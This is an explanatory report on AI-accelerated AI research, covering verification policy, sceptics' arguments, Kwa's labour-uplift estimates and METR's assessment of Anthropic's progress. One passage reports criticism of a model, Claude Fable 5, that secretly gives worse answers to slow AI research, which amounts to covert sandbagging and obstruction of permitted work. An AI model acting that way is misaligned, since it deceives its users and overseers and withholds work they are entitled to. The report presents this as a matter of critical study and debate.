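Ball would start by checking whether companies do what they have promised. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. Neither law provides a way to verify in advance that a company follows its own plan. Ball compares this to requiring companies to publish their accounts in a world without auditors. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the California law, and the two sides had no trusted institution to settle the dispute.

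Ball proposes private verification bodies under federal oversight. They would check companies' safety claims, publish some findings and report others to the government. A new law could create them, or an insurer could require verification before covering a developer. The cost of financial audits suggests that verification might be affordable. Ball, who used OpenAI's Codex to analyse the data, puts the average audit fee at under 0.1 percent of a public company's revenue. He discloses that he advises a nonprofit working on AI verification and holds a small stake in an AI insurance startup.

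Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a similar proposal called "radical optionality". Its supporters want governments to spend heavily now to keep their options open, beginning with public disclosure, confidential reports to agencies and then audits. They worry much more about counterproductive rules than about the amount spent.

Ball lists several ways in which his plan could fail. Verification could cost so much that new companies could not enter the market. The verifiers could become too friendly with the industry or join it in lobbying against newcomers, or verification could become a formality. The plan's design also limits it, because verifiers would mainly check whether a company kept its own promises. A developer whose policy allowed it to continue without a reliable way to monitor its models could pass every check. Pachocki's mandatory standards would close that gap,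 but only if somebody can write them well, which Ball doubts.

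## The view that the loop is weak or overstated

Brakel wants limits on automated research and Pachocki wants to pursue it under safeguards, but both think the feedback loop is strong enough to justify unusual measures. Some sceptics doubt that AI has sped up AI research much. In the June 2026 Scientific American article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University expects steady progress that may or may not get faster. Other sceptics accept the speed-up but doubt that it will compound. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects models to become central to building other models, but he expects progress to stay closer to linear than exponential. Proof that AI has sped up research would weaken Giansiracusa's doubts but not Lambert's.

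Sceptics make four main claims: that code output is not research progress, that today's gains come from ordinary tool use, that there is no single "self" to improve, and that companies profit from dramatic predictions. A person can accept any one of these and reject the rest.

### Code output is not research progress

Alongside its 80 percent figure, Anthropic reported that its engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. Giansiracusa thinks such numbers show a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". When code takes less effort to write, engineers have reason to write more of it, including code that was not worth the effort before. The code's value to the company could therefore have grown much less than eightfold.

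People also still direct much of the work. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* ("AI Has Begun to 'Improve Itself', Are We Really Finished?", 2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives figures from Google DeepMind. By September 2026, AI wrote 91.3 percent of the company's code changes, but only 11.9 percent of its merge requests (proposals to add code to the shared codebase) were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The column concludes that the other 88.1 percent still depended on people to set directions, correct mistakes or rewrite important parts. That may overstate the human share, because a request that took three short instructions is counted with one that an engineer largely rewrote.

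Many recent gains come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. This works well for code and mathematics, but Salvaggio argues that progress there doesn't mean models are improving at the other things they would need to do to build their successors.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but experts firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers argue that agents cannot learn from an automatic score how to decide what evidence would settle a question, or when to abandon an approach and start again. They disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also concede that AI research might speed up without the open-ended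 skills they tested.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answers that AI research has plenty of checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He adds that methods developed for a narrow purpose often turn out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it later proved good at generating images. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objects that finding a measure agents cannot game is most of the work.

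Evidence that AI help makes models improve faster, by measures other than the amount of code, would answer the sceptics' claim that agents merely produce more code. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is such evidence. Salvaggio replies that many of METR's measures rely on benchmarks, which again favour tasks with checkable answers. Even so, it is now hard to maintain that the extra code has made no difference to research. The sceptics have a stronger case when they say that the code figures cannot show how large the difference is.

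### Today's gains are ordinary tool use

Programmers have long used compilers, which translate code into instructions a chip can run, to build better compilers, and chip designers use today's chips to design the next ones. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that every feedback loop eventually runs into a limit. For instance, smartphone sales and capabilities grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when the market was saturated.

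More than a decade ago, the technologist Ramez Naam made a similar argument about Intel, summarised in The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015). Intel had tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, working on better processors. This produced Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but no sudden takeoff. The work also got harder, even with better design tools. Research by the Stanford economist Charles Jones and others, cited by 凤凰网, found that keeping Moore's law going required more than 18 times as many researchers.

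In reply to Naam, the programmer William Hertling agreed that there would be no sudden takeoff but argued that Moore's law and the ability to copy computers might still transform the world sooner than most people expected. The comparison with chips is therefore a better argument against an explosion than against rapid change.

In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Richard Pickering accepts that models generate training data, write code and evaluate other models, but he calls this AI-assisted development because people choose the objectives and check the data. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise present coding agents as a "normal technology" in *at a glance*, a guide to their essays.

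The comparison between AI agents and compilers gets weaker as people do less of the research. A compiler does not choose which program to write, so it would be misleading to call agents tools in the same sense if they chose research projects, ran them and decided what to do next. Models at Anthropic already complete some research with only high-level supervision, which goes well beyond what a compiler does. But that supervision can include choosing the project, which is the part Pickering cares about.

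A lasting rise in the rate of AI progress, without a matching rise in staff or chips, would be stronger evidence against the comparison with chip-design software, which never produced such a rise. METR's estimate is a hint of one, but it covers a single company over a short period, while the record for Moore's law covers decades.

### There is no single "self" that improves

Even when a model helps with its own development, its developer still needs researchers, training data, chips and some way of telling whether a change has helped. Salvaggio therefore asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He quotes the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". In coding, the signal might be a set of tests that a program must pass. Somebody has to write those tests and replace them when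 they are no longer useful, and Salvaggio argues that models cannot yet do this equally well for every part of their own development.

He compares a loop without outside direction to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker until there is only noise. A thousand agents may all be copies of one model, with the same training and similar behaviour. If they all take the same approach, adding another thousand mostly adds repetition.

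An older version of this criticism concerns definitions. An essay that appeared on United Photo Press World as *why computers wont make themselves* (2021) compares I. J. Good with Anselm, the medieval theologian who tried to prove God's existence from a definition of God. The essay claims that Good's argument likewise depends largely on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

Many people outside AI companies help produce the data that models learn from, so the "self" in self-improvement would have to include them. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) describes a $10 billion industry that sells practice tasks to AI developers in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*. An expert in corporate buyouts, for example, might build a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, which a model then trains on. But AI agents now help with every part of this process.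 Patel also thinks AI could take over data work. He and a Princeton student compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

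The philosopher Toby Ord avoids the problem by defining recursive self-improvement very broadly. His definition includes processes in which people still do almost all the work, and those in which AI builds an entirely new system instead of modifying itself. Such a loop can run through a whole company and requires only that better models help the company produce the next ones sooner. The head of Google DeepMind also used the term broadly on November 29, according to 凤凰网, when he said that Google had recursive self-improvement working internally. He meant that one generation of AI takes part in designing, developing and testing the next.

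Salvaggio's question is therefore a good reason to distrust the phrase, but it does not rule out a loop that includes people. The question matters most for predictions that the loop will soon run without them. A developer could test those predictions by keeping its staff out of an automated laboratory for three months and seeing whether the laboratory's models got better at research. OpenAI's research intern would probably make little progress in such a test, because it still often needs human help.

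### Companies gain from dramatic claims

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and soon after a funding round that valued it at nearly $1 trillion. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". Giansiracusa did not believe that Anthropic's call for the option to slow down was genuine, because he thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's questions about whether it had overstated what its systems can do.

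Salvaggio's article appeared in November, the day before the date he gives for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which had a target valuation of 1.4 trillion dollars. He notes that Anthropic both commissioned the METR report and redacted parts of it. Warnings about self-improvement can help such a company by suggesting to investors that its technology is extraordinarily powerful and by making the company look responsible while it keeps building.

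A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Drug companies profit from saying their drugs work, so regulators ask for trials, and many of the drugs do work. Some observers also think AI companies believe their own warnings. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw some marketing in Anthropic's essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

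Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, thinks the culture at OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerates the danger of AI out of sincere anxiety. Many employees were already anxious about AI, and working alongside thousands of agents has made them more so. Lambert is very uncertain, though, because the companies may have made frightening breakthroughs that they have not announced. He also expects a stock-market listing to put pressure on research, because shareholders will examine the companies' costs. He doubts that the companies can keep devoting the same share of their computing power to research as the total grows.

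The charge that companies' warnings are marketing would be much weaker if independent experts saw the unredacted evidence and reached the same conclusions, or if companies kept up their warnings even when the warnings clearly cost them money. Neither has clearly happened. The blogger invertedpassion acknowledges the redactions and Anthropic's interest in a high share price, but still concludes that a crude form of the loop is running. However, much of his evidence comes from METR's report and from charts that Anthropic showed to investors.

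Amodei's proposal of November 30, made after Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, is more telling. 凤凰网 reports that he asked Congress to freeze newly trained breakthrough models for 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use them to build successors. Such a law would slow Anthropic's own research, so a wish to sell shares at the listing does not fully explain the proposal. However, it would also slow Anthropic's rivals, which a leading company might welcome.

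### Accepting the speed-up but not the explosion

Lambert says a true self-improvement loop must meet three conditions. Models must be able to keep producing better models, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. He expects friction to prevent all three from being met. Agents are good at raising one score at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Adding agents brings diminishing returns, and scarce resources and company politics slow the work in ways AI can do little about. He would reconsider if AI made foundational breakthroughs that required imagination.

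Naam, the technologist who used the Intel example, now estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI already helps to improve itself, but that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

A system could improve itself forever without an intelligence explosion. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, gives an example in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a time T, intelligence is then roughly proportional to T × log(T). Between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000 it rises by a factor of only about 2.2, compared with 2 under linear growth. Nobody knows whether AI research follows this formula, but the example undermines Good's statement that an explosion would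 "unquestionably" follow. The post puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

Faster AI progress also does not necessarily mean faster social change. The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats accelerating growth in intelligence and a sharp break in human history as separate parts of the singularity prediction. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that models will get better but doubts that the economy will change as quickly, because businesses take time to adopt new technology.

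More evidence about present models may not settle these disagreements. Lambert describes a podcast on which three AI researchers largely agreed about what current training methods can do, but differed on when AI would give researchers a tenfold labour uplift. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said about two years, while Charlie O'Neill said five to ten. Opinions can also change quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel says that earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, partly because of METR's findings and AI's progress in fields with checkable answers.

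### Ordinary rules instead of special limits

If AI that helps with research is just another productivity tool, governments can rely mostly on the kinds of law they already have, which don't require an estimate of how close an intelligence explosion is. Product rules could cover a coding agent that introduces a dangerous flaw, labour law could protect programmers who lose their jobs, and competition authorities could act against a developer that uses its lead to shut out rivals. Securities regulators could examine what companies tell investors about self-improvement.

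DeepLearning.AI supports regulating dangerous applications but wants fundamental technology to advance as quickly as possible. It considers a global pause a bad idea, and Giansiracusa thinks one is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that extraordinary government intervention could become a way to skip the harder work of ordinary AI governance.

On this view, restricting models' help with AI research does harm and prevents little. Willison found Anthropic's justification for restricting Claude Fable 5 "pretty science-fiction", and he objected to a model that would secretly give worse answers in order to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. The limits on Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research also hindered testing of the company's claims, because they prevented Kirgis and colleagues from evaluating Anthropic's strongest model.

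Sceptics who doubt the speed-up itself have the strongest case against special limits. Lambert accepts the speed-up, and he expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years even without an explosion. If AI progress only doubled in pace and then stayed there, developers and governments would have half as long to test each new generation of models. Naam says better data is needed. Ordinary product, labour and competition rules would do little to provide it, but the reporting requirements that Chan and colleagues propose could supply some.

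## How much faster AI research has become

Most figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 measure activity, such as how much code people produce or how much they spend on agents. The most direct evidence on whether models are improving faster as a result is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which compares how fast the company's models improved before October 2025 with how fast they have improved since.

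### Anthropic's code and test scores

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's merged code and succeeded on 76 percent of its hardest coding tasks. It also reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer and a 52-fold speedup of training code. The 80 percent figure is the weakest evidence of faster research because it shows only who wrote the code.

The eightfold increase at least measures output, in lines of code per engineer. Anthropic reports that this stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. The eightfold figure compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, although Tom's Hardware quotes a version that uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement"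 of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have one less reason to pad the total.

The other two results measure what a model can do on set tasks. The 76 percent success rate is for May 2026, on coding tasks with the least precise instructions, and was up 50 percentage points in six months. A model that completes about three in four such tasks instead of one in four is far more useful to an engineer, but someone still has to find the wrong results, and the success rate does not account for the time that takes. The 52-fold speedup is an even less direct measure of research, because it comes from one kind of task with a clear numerical goal. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic reported all these figures itself, without an outside audit.

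### From eight times the code to faster researchers

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used standard economic models to estimate the labour uplift implied by an eightfold increase in code. Such an increase does not mean that research output also rises eightfold.

In the simplest model, research output depends on the amount of code and the amount of other work, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

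output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

To be cautious, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M, output then grows by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI help. He sets β at one half, roughly the middle of what people he asked found reasonable. With M at 8, the labour uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

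This model assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. Kwa also tried a more general model in which he could vary this assumption, and the estimated uplift hardly changed. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and experiments, researchers would spend less of their time coding, so AI would have to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to write eight times as much code as before. They would spend 17 percent of their time on code and have much more time for other work, which gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is a very good replacement for other work, researchers would code almost all day, and AI would need to make each hour only 4.2 times as productive to reach the same total. The uplift would then be 3.07.

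The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. An eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30 percent and 4.3 if it was 70 percent. Kwa says he is very unsure about β and set it at one half for simplicity. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they had coding agents.

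AI probably also speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, more than code that an expensive training run depends on. When Kwa allowed for this, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

He takes three objections more seriously, all of which concern the quality of the extra code:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4, and the uplift falls to roughly 2.
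- People may write code that is barely worth having. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a web page for watching long agent runs, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. They would not have written either by hand.
- Researchers may not divide their time sensibly. The models assume that people spend each hour where it helps research most, but some may write more code because working with agents is fun.

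Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of this rise, because AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period and the newer models do not seem much wordier than the older ones.

But the objections have a larger effect when combined. If AI used 1.5 times as many lines as a person would for the same task, and half of the remaining code had no value, the real increase would be about 2.7-fold. With β at one half, the uplift would be only 1.6. However, Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code is probably too cautious. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, his first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

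Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 a reasonable central guess, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. He converts this labour uplift into a pace of AI progress using a rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the uplift to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.5 makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic could report in April 2026 that AI had sped up its progress by "well short" of a factor of two while its researchers were getting more than twice as much done.

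### What OpenAI spends on agents

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents by what that use would cost outside customers. By its own figures, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth a day in late August, while each researcher in the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a maximum of $23,000 a day.

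At 600 dollars a day, a researcher who works 250 days a year would use 150,000 dollars' worth of agent time. An outside company would pay that much only if it expected at least as much value in return. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, because serving its own staff costs it less than the list price. But the agents' time still has a cost, because OpenAI could use the chips for something else.

The spending rose unevenly. On the OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes, median spending reached about 150 dollars a day in June, stayed near there into July, and then roughly quadrupled by late August. Willison's best guess is that OpenAI's staff had just gained access to the model the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. A better model can lead people to give it more work, but it can also cost more to run, so the rise in spending doesn't show that research output quadrupled in the same few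 weeks.

In an account of agents at work, OpenAI reports that median use grew 56-fold in its research teams, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. Much of the growth therefore came from a general switch from chatbots to agents.

The Rundown AI, a newsletter, adds that OpenAI's measure of how long agents run does not show how much useful research they produce. The researchers OpenAI counts include people in support roles, and its charts of agents' success rates leave out cases with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI writes that research has many potential bottlenecks, so its overall progress will probably grow more slowly than these numbers. But it says the figures fit a broad impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

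### Why people's own estimates mislead

Staff impressions are some of the most common evidence about AI's effect on research. In a March 2026 survey that Kwa cites, the median member of Anthropic's staff reported getting four times as much done with AI. By November, Anthropic employees were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models, according to Cotra.

The meaning of such a number is not obvious. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one natural reading of the survey. On that reading, AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having technical staff who worked without it but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considers an uplift that large very unlikely. An employee who answers "four times" may be thinking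 about the tasks where AI helps most, or about work that nobody would have bothered to do without it.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's use of a staff survey, finding that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey presented them. It also cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these.

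#### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known part of that research is a randomised trial from early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have saved AI for the easy tasks, which would have made it look more useful than it was.

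Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Before they began, they had forecast that AI would cut the time a task took by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

The slowdown is out of date, since the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but the gap between perceived and actual speed is still relevant. The developers overestimated their own speedup by a factor of about 1.5, even immediately after doing the work. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the fourfold gain they reported in March would really be about 2.7-fold. There is no strong reason to expect exactly the same error, however. Kwa thinks part of the developers' error came from inexperience with AI, which is not a problem at Anthropic.

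#### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR ran a follow-up study with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the result as a material speed-up, in contrast to the earlier slowdown. But METR also concluded that its trial design had become unreliable.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial because they did not want to work without AI. Others took part but held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The trial therefore missed many of the cases with the largest gains, and METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

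Many developers also now run several agents at once. Suppose a developer starts three agents on separate tasks and all of them finish after three hours. Each task may have taken as long as before, but the developer completed three in the time one used to take. A trial that times each task separately would not measure any of this gain.

In February 2026, METR (2026) set out several alternatives. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade developers to follow the rules. METR also planned to use questionnaires and records of real work. To show how much such data exists, it noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already authored about 4 percent of commits (saved code changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Another possibility is automated analysis of agents' transcripts. Each of these methods has a weakness that the trial was designed to avoid. For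 example, transcripts show what a developer did with AI, but somebody has to guess how long the same work would have taken without it.

A randomised trial can still show whether today's AI tools help, but it now gives little idea of how much, because the developers who gain most are the least willing to be in the group without AI.

### More code, but few more releases

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 study by He and colleagues from outside the AI companies, tracked 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that the extra code was not simply bad. But reversals can miss useless code, because a company has no need to reverse a harmless feature that nobody uses.

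The other study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match the extra activity either. MIT Sloan described the study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

These results give a rough check on Kwa's formula. An increase of 180 percent means 2.8 times as much coding activity. If coding is half the job, the formula predicts about 1.7 times as much finished work, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. The gap could be smaller in AI research, because a researcher can learn from an experiment whose code is never used again, while an app developer needs customers to want a new release. It could also be larger, because experiments need chips as well as code. The comparison is a good reason to look for measures of how much the research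 improves AI models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published an assessment on November 5, 2026 that directly measures how much faster AI research has become. Its staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took about two and a half full-time people.

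Anthropic had invited METR in and given it what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the data covered each stage of training, the computing power it used, Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup from AI, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models itself.

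#### The estimate of about 2x

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI created the original index, which combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how quickly they had risen since then.

| What METR looked at | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
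|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, with other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If the central estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before. Commenting on METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of roughly 15.

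The trend on the graph depends partly on how models are dated. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Outsiders who follow only public releases see a slower trend because the company's newest models are missing. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic system card put the increase at about 1.7 times, and that the additional internal models raised it to 1.9.

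The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is more troubling than the confidence interval because it runs from hardly any acceleration to Anthropic making almost three years of progress in one year. METR favours the middle of the range, partly because of evidence it could not publish, and its team did not entirely agree.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers is also hard to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look larger than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, so their scores are a poor guide to how good the models are. Only the first explanation would mean that the acceleration was smaller than METR thinks.

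All of these numbers come from "well-specified" tasks, which a program or another model can grade, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's models are also nearing full marks on more and more of the benchmarks, and a benchmark can't show which new model is better once they all pass it.

#### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for the compute used in each kind of training, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth had helped produce the earlier trend. Compute would have had to start growing faster to explain a trend twice as steep, because growth at the same rate would have kept progress on the earlier trend.

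METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. At the central estimate, Anthropic made an extra year's worth of progress at the old pace, so AI would account for nearly ten months of it. The uncertainty in the two estimates compounds. Even if the 80 percent figure were right, AI would have added only about one month of progress if the pace had risen 1.1-fold, and about 18 months if it had risen 2.9-fold.

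METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The blogger nostalgebraist proposes one in a comment on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a discussion thread begun in 2024). The blogger points out that frontier AI progress had already sped up in the second half of 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, and attributes that earlier change almost entirely to OpenAI. Anthropic's trend did not become steeper until late 2025, when its slope roughly doubled, as OpenAI's had. Perhaps Anthropic was only then benefiting from large-scale training in reasoning, a year after OpenAI.

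Some independent evidence makes this plausible. Epoch AI found that the data on three of its four measures fitted best if reasoning models had made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. The same explanation could also partly account for METR's lower figure for all developers. If OpenAI's models were already improving quickly before October 2025, the earlier trend for the whole industry would be steeper, and the later trend would differ less from it.

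A single unusually good model may also account for part of the change. Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier Anthropic models, and such a jump can make a straight line through the later scores look steeper. According to dprkay, METR's data rule out a jump alone but fit quite well with a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. That would still be a large acceleration, though smaller than METR's central estimate.

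These explanations mainly weaken the argument that because progress sped up as coding agents improved, the agents must be the reason. Agents might still have helped Anthropic build its reasoning training, or Mythos itself. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should settle at the new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024, unless something else speeds it up again.

#### What Anthropic redacted

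METR had evidence besides timing, but readers cannot see most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

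Anthropic says it redacted the information because it could help other developers. This is believable, since a table of which methods had saved the most computing power would be very useful to a rival. But a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason. Outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart, and both lead to the same redactions here.

The hidden evidence might not settle the question even if Anthropic published it. METR writes that much of it can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure about it. Publishing it would still let other experts argue for a different interpretation, which they can't do now.

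#### How far an outsider can rely on it

There are several reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Markus Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

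In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall. METR added in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then.

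Other features of the arrangement are less reassuring. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. METR disclosed all of this itself, which counts in its favour, but it still relied on Anthropic's permission, which left it in a weaker position than an evaluator with a legal right of access.

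Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, because the change shows in Epoch AI's public index. The size of the increase is harder to verify because it depends on scores for unreleased models and on choices about how to analyse them. A doubling is only one of the figures that the published data allow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists most of these limits and still considers the central finding significant.

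The 80 percent share credited to AI is the hardest figure to check, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Kwa's calculation from the amount of code offers a partial cross-check. It implies that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast in the spring of 2026, while METR's central figures imply about 1.8 times by the autumn. This agreement depends on the assumptions in both calculations. Using different assumptions, Cotra infers from METR's doubling that the labour uplift may be about 10, four times Kwa's central guess.

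## What models can and cannot do in AI research

Models could produce a labour uplift above 2 without being able to replace researchers, because faster engineering helps even if people still make every important decision. Suppose choosing projects and judging results take a fifth of a researcher's time. If agents did everything else instantly, the researcher could get at most five times as much done. To go beyond that, models would have to take over some of the judgement.

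Epoch AI has made a first list of the work that goes into AI research at a frontier company, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Each task is rated from 0 to 5 for how much current models automate it. Research can also be divided more simply into five steps: choosing a problem, designing a test, running it, reading the result and knowing when to stop. Models are now very good at running experiments but much less reliable at the other four steps.

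### Two tests of whole projects

Most tests of AI research ability give a model a number to improve. Two experiments from 2026 gave agents whole projects instead.

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The questions were about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that the data had changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for chips and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave its paper on personas a 2 and its paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

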